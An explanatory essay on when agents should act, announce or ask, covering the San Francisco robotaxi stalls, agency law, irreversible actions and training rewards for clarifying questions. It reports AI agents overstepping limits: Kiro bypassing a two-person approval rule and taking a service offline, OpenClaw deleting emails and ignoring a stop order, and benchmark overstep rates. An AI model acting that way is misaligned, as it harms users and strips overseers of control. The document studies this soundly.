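A robot's reply has to be more specific than the order it received. If the robot is told to close the valve by the pump and replies "closing the valve by the pump", the operator can't tell which valve it will close. A reply such as "closing the left valve, tag 14" identifies the valve. Sherman's answer to Grant was also more specific than his order, because Sherman added his own plan to Grant's aim.

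| Problem with the order | Repeating the words | Stating the planned action |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver misheard a word or number | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| The order has two readings, and the sender knows the scene | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| The order has two readings, and the sender doesn't know that a second valve exists | Misses it | Catches it only if some detail surprises the sender |
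| The order leaves out a limit, such as how hard to turn | Misses it | Catches it only if the receiver says how it will do the job |
| The sender chose the wrong action | May catch it, since the sender hears the order again | May catch it |

In the third row, the operator might hear "left valve", look at a drawing with one valve on it, and say "yes". A read-back of "left of two valves" would be much better. A read-back also works only if the sender listens to it, and people who hear hundreds of correct ones may stop paying close attention.

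### Unless otherwise directed

The US Navy's practice of command by negation needs even fewer replies. A ship's captain reports a planned action to a superior and then carries it out unless the superior forbids it. The message often includes the abbreviation UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed". The Navy extended the practice from single ships to whole task forces in the 1980s, when faster fighting and large volumes of sensor data made it impractical for one officer to direct every unit.

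Suppose a superior receives 40 plans an hour and objects to two. If captains had to wait for permission, the superior would need to send 40 replies, and every ship would stand idle until its reply came. Under command by negation, captains proceed unless the superior objects, so the superior sends only two replies and doesn't delay anyone when busy. The right to object is useless unless the superior at least skims the plans, and a subordinate can weaken it by sending the notice just before acting.

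On a poor link, the robot may mistake the silence after a lost message for consent. The table shows the effect for the two valves, assuming the robot is 80 per cent sure that the left one is meant and gains 10 for choosing correctly. The payoffs don't deduct anything for sending messages. On the poor link, half of the messages in each direction get lost, so a notice and an objection both get through only a quarter of the time.

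| Link, and loss from closing the wrong valve | Act without telling anyone | Announce, then act unless told not to | Ask, and halt if no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect link, loss of 30 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor link, loss of 30 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Poor link, loss of 300 | −52 | −36.5 | 2.5 |

On a perfect link, announcing works as well as asking and spares the operator most of the replies. On the poor link, announcing is still the best choice when the penalty for a mistake is 30. It is a very bad one when the penalty is 300, because silence raises the robot's confidence in the left valve only from 80 to 84 per cent, whereas on a perfect link it would make the robot certain.

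An automatic receipt would help by letting the robot know that its notice had arrived, although the objection could still get lost on the way back. How soon the objection must arrive depends on whether the robot can undo the action. An objection that arrives five minutes late still does some good if the robot can reopen the valve without harm, but if closing the valve wrecks the machine upstairs at once, the objection must arrive beforehand to prevent the damage.

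### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

An agent that gives notice of what it intends to do can proceed even if nobody reads the notice, but one that asks a question can get stuck if nobody answers. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis, which were left standing in the road when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars sometimes request advice from a remote assistant before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these assistants answer specific requests but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and a car may reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

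Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service, that some traffic signals had failed by noon that day and that its cars managed well for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

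Between noon and 11 pm, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops were caused by traffic jams and other drivers, not dark signals. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, though some accounts, including those of the broadcaster KQED and the county's transportation authority, reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

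SFCTA, the transportation authority, reported that at least three cars also got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

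Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out mobile phone networks and cut the cars off from their assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested, while labelling it speculation, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests, which is closer to Smith's explanation.

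### How a queue grows

A simple model shows how waiting times can jump after hours without trouble. One operator clears 120 requests an hour on average, or one every 30 seconds. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. If λ requests arrive each hour and the operator can clear μ, the standard formula for the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

1 / (μ − λ)

| Requests an hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time to an answer |
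|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 60 requests an hour, the operator has plenty of spare time to clear a chance cluster. At 110, the operator can handle only ten extra requests an hour, so a cluster of ten takes about an hour to clear, and another has probably formed by then. At 120, the operator has no spare time and can never catch up.

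The formula also gives how much each question delays the others. When requests rise from 60 to 61 an hour, each of the other 60 waits about one second longer, for a total of a minute. When they rise from 110 to 111, each of the other 110 waits 40 seconds longer, for a total of 73 minutes. The car that sent the extra request waits less than seven minutes. If it weighs only its own delay against the value of an answer, it will ask far too readily, even if it calculates perfectly. A dispatcher could correct this by sending every car a penalty to include in that calculation, which would rise with the length of the queue.

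Unrelated requests for help tend to be spread out over the day. One car meets a fallen branch at ten and another a badly parked lorry at noon, so a modest number of assistants can serve a large fleet. But a blackout leads hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem within minutes. If requests arrive at 180 an hour for one hour, our operator ends that hour with 60 waiting, and the last of these will wait another half hour. Even if requests then drop back to 60 an hour, the backlog takes another hour to clear.

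The number of requests alone may not explain what happened to Waymo. Suppose it had about 70 assistants on duty that day, and its cars crossed all 7,000 dark signals between noon and 6 pm, sending a request at each one. Every assistant would have received about 17 requests an hour, or one every three and a half minutes, which most people could keep up with. The requests may have come in a much sharper burst, taken a long time to judge in gridlocked junctions, or reached the assistants inefficiently, as Smith suspected. The assistants were also serving other cities. And stalled cars caused jams, which led to more stops and so could lengthen the queue further.

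### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo's main fix made many of the questions unnecessary. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there can account for the dark signals. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told city supervisors in March that cars in this situation "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a system for prioritizing problems.

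Telling the fleet once that the power is out in an area takes much less work than answering hundreds of cars one by one, but it covers only the part of the question that the cars have in common. Each car now has to judge without a second opinion whether its own junction is clear. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants used to say "wait", and Waymo's filing doesn't give that figure.

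Faster answers would also shorten the queue, but they could be less accurate. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked its remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, does not indicate that the assistant was rushed. An assistant with 40 cars waiting would be more likely to make the same mistake.

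The plant could face the same problem as in the blackout, on a smaller scale. Suppose it sends six robots to six pumps, all with the same out-of-date drawing, and each finds two valves where the drawing shows one. Sending six photographs would tie up the radio link for much of an hour. If the robots can receive one another's messages, the first can ask its question while the others hold theirs, and the operator can answer all six at once: "Drawing is old. At every pump, close the valve with the red tag."

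### Critics and regulators

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions as their fleets grow, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The queue model supports tying conditions to fleet size, since an uncertain situation that affects many cars produces more simultaneous questions in a larger fleet. Adding assistants in proportion to the fleet keeps the wait from getting worse, but a jam of 3,000 cars is still harder to clear than one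 of 300.

When San Francisco's supervisors pressed Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised but could not say how many staff it had added to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help, so outsiders cannot work out the load on the assistants.

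California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. The DMV can now also restrict the size of a fleet; previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, so it doesn't help a car waiting at a dark traffic signal.

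In May, the CPUC asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had protested the expansion, citing the blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the protest out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety, and made no finding on what went wrong in December.

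By then, Waymo cars had helped to jam San Francisco again, during the fireworks on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people had come into the city. A marker for blackouts does not help the cars deal with crowds. The mayor asked the state for tougher standards, including proof that the cars can cope with large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

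The DMV had learned of stalled cars mainly from social media and the news, so its new rules require companies to report them and to state whether several cars from the same company got stuck at once. But according to the Assembly committee's paper, a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. More than 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops in December ended with the car driving on by itself, so companies would not have to report those stops.

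## Irreversible actions and the limits of authority

The Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions had permission to cross and only needed to know whether it was safe. Other agents know what their principal wants but not what they may do to achieve it. The robot in the basement might be certain that the operator wants the left valve closed, then find a padlock on it that it could cut in seconds. The operator didn't know about the lock, so the command doesn't settle whether the robot may cut it.

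### Wants and permissions

One policy is for an agent to infer the user's unstated preferences but interpret its permissions narrowly. An agent told to "find me a cheap flight" should guess that the user doesn't want a 19-hour stopover, but it shouldn't buy the ticket, because the user only asked it to find a flight.

The reason for this policy is that mistakes about permission are usually harder to correct than mistakes about the goal. If the agent misjudges the goal, the principal can usually reject the result. If it misjudges its permission, it has already spent the money or cut the lock, so withdrawing permission comes too late, and the loss may fall on someone who gave no order. If the agent holds back instead, the principal can easily grant permission later. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since nobody lists everything an agent must not do.

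Technical access is also a poor guide to what an agent is authorized to do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The policy has problems, though. Almost every command carries unstated permissions. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy a folder has evidently agreed to let it move files, and an assistant that asked about each one would be useless. It can also be hard to separate what the user wants from what they have permitted. If the command is "delete the old drafts", doubt about which drafts count as old is doubt about both the goal and the permission. A generous reading of the goal can also expand the permission, because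 an agent that decides the user really wants to free up disk space will find much more to delete.

As a reasonable compromise, the agent could assume permission for steps the task ordinarily needs, but require clearer instructions for steps that are harder to undo or affect more people. The robot could then clear debris from the valve without asking, but it should ask about the lock.

### What the law expects of human agents

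Courts have long had to decide who pays when an agent misreads an order. In 1864 a Liverpool merchant named Livingston wrote to his agents in Mauritius for 500 tons of sugar, and allowed 50 tons more or less if that helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons within his price limit, and shipped that. Livingston refused it, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), the House of Lords found that his letter could support either his reading or the agents'. It held that a principal who gives an order with two meanings cannot disown what the agent did in good faith on one of them.

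A letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, so the agents could not easily have asked. Later judges took account of faster communications. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff said in the Court of Appeal that the agent's reading must be reasonable in the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the instruction itself, the agent may have to ask before acting, provided there is time. The duty to ask therefore depends partly on how easily the agent can do so.

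The courts are stricter when an agent goes beyond its instructions in an emergency. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company had a load of tomatoes going bad during a strike and sold them locally without contacting their owner. The company had to pay damages because it could have reached him first, even though the sale may have looked sensible.

These rules determine who bears a loss after it happens. They are less useful when no payment can replace what the agent destroyed. A program also has no money to pay damages, so any liability falls on the people or companies behind it.

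### Why irreversible losses are different

Suppose an email agent is 95 per cent sure that its user wants 1,000 old messages gone. If it is right, the user gains 1. If it is wrong and has deleted them permanently, the user loses 50, so permanent deletion has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.55. If the agent moves the messages to the bin instead and the user has time to restore them, the user loses only 1 from a mistake, and the expected value is 0.9. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, but the bin is better because the user can still undo a mistake.

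The risk of an irreversible, ruinous mistake also accumulates, and later good work cannot make up for one as it can for an ordinary mistake. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ruinous mistake on each action has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in 1,000 actions.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner cannot avoid an irreversible outcome if all it knows about an action's effects is the average next state. Suppose a robot that drives down a wet ramp ends up either on dry floor or in deep water. The average of those two positions may be a harmless-looking spot where the robot never ends up.

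*A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) objects more broadly that expected-value reasoning is insufficient where rare losses are extreme. It proposes requiring an agent to reach a threshold of evidence before any irreversible step, however plausible the agent already finds the condition for taking that step. The objection goes too far, since a calculation that includes the rare loss at its true size and probability gives it full weight. But an agent seldom knows either number, and a fixed requirement, such as reading a valve's tag before turning the valve, doesn't depend on the agent's estimates.

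Waiting can also cause a permanent loss, so an agent shouldn't refuse every irreversible step. For example, if an agent has to cut a padlock to keep a pump motor from flooding, the operator can replace the padlock more easily than the motor.

### Learning to avoid catastrophe by asking

Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works, which fails if a single mistake can be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. Nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, so an agent that learns only by trying them can do no better than guess.

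An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), models an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each of T rounds, the agent faces a new situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, calculated as the product of its chances in each round. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

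Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over enough rounds the risks add up to near certainty.

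To get a positive result, they assume that:

- the mentor always answers (it can make mistakes, but the agent is then only about as safe as the mentor)
- an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one, with a difference in risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations
- the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless
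- the agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and normally follows it. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning, and whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. The learning limits the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm each mistake can do. If n numbers describe a situation, then apart from constant factors

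regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T

As T grows, the total regret shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where an action can permanently close off better states. The agent's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, and the number of questions it asks grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table applies that rate with every constant factor set to 1, so its figures indicate the trend but are not forecasts.

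| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Over a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

A camera image of two valves contains far more than ten numbers, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on constant asking when n is large. They also acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that it needs perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has achieved. Still, they prove that an agent can, in principle, become nearly self-sufficient without making the fatal mistakes that trial and error would require.

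The robot in the basement also lacks a mentor who always answers. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that an agent which always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. A cautious agent does better by acting only in situations close to familiar ones, and only until the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If every situation is very unfamiliar, however, the agent has no safe way to learn and should always abstain. These results assume that abstaining does no harm, which isn't true while the basement is flooding.

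### Taking the reversible step first

An agent can often avoid the problem by taking a reversible step first. It can copy a file before deleting it, save an email as a draft before sending it, or rename a database table and wait a week before removing it. This gives the principal a chance to object while the agent keeps working.

This works only if the principal checks in time. An email due on Friday will be late if nobody reads the draft by then, and many email services permanently delete messages in the bin after about a month. A copy is also useless if the same mistake destroys it, such as when the agent stores it on the disk it is about to wipe.

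Some actions have no reversible version. Once an agent has read private messages or shown a customer list to a competitor, no later step can undo the disclosure. Keeping a backup can itself exceed the agent's authority, as when someone asks an agent to erase medical records and it saves a copy in case the request was a mistake. Reversible steps can also add up to something hard to reverse. Moving one file back takes a second, but if an agent moves 5,000 files into new folders without keeping a list, nobody may be able to restore the old arrangement.

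In the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, what people could see, stop or reverse depended on both the model and how much the agent did between the points where it involved them.

### An instruction that went missing

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an open-source agent called OpenClaw go through her email. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that she had told it to "confirm before acting". The agent deleted emails without asking and carried on after she ordered it to stop. According to Yue's explanation, reported by TechCrunch, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the software compressed its record of the conversation and lost her original instruction.

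The user's command clearly required the agent to wait, so better detection of ambiguity would not have helped. An agent that has lost an instruction also has no reason to ask for clarification about it. The remedy is to keep such a limit outside the conversation, in software that blocks a deletion until the user approves it.

### How often agents overstep

Agents also exceed their authority while the instruction is still in their context. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark built from 44 real cases of agents overstepping, drawn from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers.

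The researchers turned each case into a contract with three parts: the instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and the actions that went beyond the instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there in a reply. Language models then built a working simulation around each contract, in which the agent could finish the job with or without overstepping. The software didn't block the forbidden action, and nothing in the materials warned against it. The researchers added 242 tasks to the original 44 by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

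The evaluation covered all 286 tasks on four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as at high (19.1 per cent). Agents also overstepped in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task.

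In ordinary work, agents probably overstep less often than the one task in five that Zhang and colleagues conclude users can expect. That conclusion is too strong because they built every task around a known failure and added something to provoke it. However, their judge checked only for the actions listed in each contract and would have missed others.

Two of the 14 kinds of pressure resemble the problems in earlier sections: a vague limit on how far the agent may go, and a phrase with two readings. Others include an expired instruction that still seems to apply, a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route, and a person without authority who makes the forbidden action sound reasonable. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures like these led to overstepping in 23.5 per cent of runs, compared with 17.6 per cent for malicious text planted in the agent's materials. Developers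 have worked hard on resistance to planted instructions, which may explain the difference. The paper doesn't give a rate for each kind of pressure, so we can't tell how much of the overstepping came from ambiguity.

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an overstep, the agent asked only after its first overstep. If only questions asked before the first overstep count, the rates become about 5 and 25 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps on its first action has had no chance to ask. The agents that asked may also have been more careful in other ways.

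### When people write the rules

The simulated principal in those tests answered immediately and refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, but people are more lenient. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

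One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model decided in advance which actions needed approval. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided what needed approval | Approval requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
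|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as every action needed it | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A language model | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the assistant asked, and then they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the user's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Perhaps people assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything objectionable, though the study did not test this. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable, but the difference from the second was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned late recruits to the third group without randomising.

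All 31 people whose assistant, under their own rules, asked to call the airport said yes. These approvals weaken the case for using "ask" as a default safeguard, particularly when the agent asks about something the user would never have requested. Approval is a form of permission, however, so an approved action is arguably no longer overreach. Some people may have wanted the call, and refusing mattered less than it would in life because no real money or messages were involved.

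### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance that touches on these choices. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to stay within what its principals have authorised. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

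OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. For longer tasks, the Spec calls for easily reversible actions and an agreed scope of autonomy, which can include when to check in. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the aim as filling in missing details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

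OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree, but OpenAI puts more weight on settling the agent's scope beforehand, and Anthropic on judgement at the time. A scope agreed beforehand can't cover an obstacle nobody knew about, such as a padlock, and judgement at the time works only if the agent recognises that a step is destructive. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but accepts that rules make most sense where errors would do so much harm that predictability becomes critical, as is the case with many irreversible actions.

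Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 15 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 18 per cent.

Software can enforce some limits whatever the model does. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, its programming agent Claude Code can only read files by default and needs a person's approval before it changes anything, though users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. A similar approval requirement on Yue's inbox would still have applied after the agent lost her instruction, unless she had already given the agent lasting permission to delete.

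## Training agents to act, ask or halt

Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct their models to ask when a request is genuinely unclear. But training also shapes how the models behave, and much of it rewards them for filling in missing details without asking.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Software tools need arguments, such as a city or a date, and a language model tends to make up a plausible one when the user hasn't provided it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, attribute the made-up arguments they observed to models' initial training, in which they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. They asked ten volunteers to write 1,000 instructions for real tools, then sorted the faulty ones by type. Of the faulty instructions, 56.0 per cent lacked key information, 17.3 per cent contained errors, 15.3 per cent requested something the tools could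 not do, and 11.3 per cent had several possible readings.

Noisy ToolBench, a benchmark with a simulated user, covers these four faults. The table shows how often two models asked the expected question or, when the tools could not do the job, declined it. Each model ran once with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and once with a prompt telling it to check the instruction before every tool call.

| Fault in the instruction | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, told to check | o3-mini, ordinary prompt | o3-mini, told to check |
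|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 52% | 90% | 0% | 78% |
| Several readings | 18% | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| Errors | 12% | 60% | 0% | 58% |
| Beyond the tools | 10% | 92% | 0% | 40% |

Both models could ask good questions but often didn't until the prompt told them to. This suggests that the problem is more their learned default behavior than their ability. Wang and colleagues did not compare these models with one trained another way, so the results don't show whether next-token prediction causes this default.

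The rewards used later in training may be equally to blame. Suppose a training program gives an agent 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else, and provides nobody to answer its questions. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of a command scores 0.8 on average by guessing and 0 by asking or halting. Guessing is still the better choice when the agent is only 10 per cent sure, because a wrong guess scores the same as stopping to wait, even if the robot wrecks the machine upstairs.

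Adding a user who answers questions is only a partial solution. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end of a conversation does not show which questions helped. If an agent chooses three questions from a list of ten, it has 720 possible sequences to try and receives only one reward per attempt.

### Rewarding the information a question brings

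Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question separately. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. Their setting was τ-bench (tau-bench), a simulation in which an agent uses software tools to serve the customers of a shop or an airline. Training goes as follows:

1. After a tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's result. It then writes one question or declines to ask.
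2. A language model playing the customer, with the customer's full goal in its prompt, answers the question.
3. The program compares the probability that the clarifier assigns to the text of that goal with and without the exchange. The reward is the rise in average log probability per token. Declining to ask earns 0.
4. The clarifier tries several questions at the same point, and training makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely.

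In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm the size and colour she had already given scored −0.05. Asking how she wanted to pay led her to give the gift card's number and scored 0.65, meaning that the tokens of her goal became almost twice as probable on average.

The clarifier was trained only on shop tasks. It raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, asking 1.2 questions per task. That average gives shop and airline tasks equal weight, although the test had 115 shop tasks and only 50 airline tasks. A typical agent completed fewer than two more shop tasks and about three more airline tasks. The benefit's transfer to airline tasks is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

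The gain was small partly because the agents were weak. Qwen3-8B completed only 18 per cent of tasks even when the customer explained everything at the start. It completed 15.4 per cent with no clarifier and 17.8 per cent with the trained one, so the questions achieved nearly all the improvement possible from better information.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. The resulting clarifier did equally well in the shop, but Qwen3-8B's success at the airline fell to 8.0 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent without any questions. Evidently, questions that the judge rates highly do not always help the agent. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to ask about images, could have the same problem. It gives half a point to any question that ends in a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and further rewards for using certain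 keywords, differing from the user's own question and resembling a question written by a person. Only the last comes close to checking whether the reply will be useful.

As described earlier, information gain ignores how much harm a mistake about each detail would do. The clarifier also runs only after a tool call, which can be too late. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total cost. A robot with this kind of clarifier might turn a valve before asking whether it was the right one.

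### CIGAsk's reward

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that trains the model doing the task to ask its own clarifying questions. The model receives a question and, in the main test, a table of financial figures. It can think, ask up to three clarifying questions, or answer. GPT-4o plays the user. It has access to the user's intended meaning, and its prompt instructs it to reveal only the detail the model asks for.

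The reward for a conversation is

R = F + 0.3 × ΣG + B

F measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. G is the information gained from each reply:

G = log P(correct answer, given the conversation) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply)

A frozen model supplies these probabilities, and the program keeps G between −0.5 and 2. B depends on whether the original question was ambiguous. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question and gets 0 for answering one directly. (The training program rescales the rewards for questions and for the final result separately before combining them, so R describes what the method values, not the exact training signal.)

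Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019. If the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 before the reply and 0.8 after it, G is log 2, or about 0.69.

| What the model does | F | 0.3 × G | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 1.51 |
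| Asks for "more context", learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answers at once and happens to be right | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Answers at once and is wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A model that answers immediately and is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.2. It would get a higher reward by asking a useless question and then answering wrongly. The bonus B therefore encourages a model to ask questions just for the reward, and G has to reward useful questions more than useless ones.

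Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of the parts to see what each contributed. They tested it on PACIFIC, a set of financial questions.

| Training | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewards for the final answer | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
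| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

These results support the argument that rewarding only finished work teaches an agent to guess. When only the final answer earned a reward, the model asked for clarification on 8.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions, although a helpful user was available throughout. Part of the reason may be that the model never asked for clarification before this training, so there were few such requests to reinforce.

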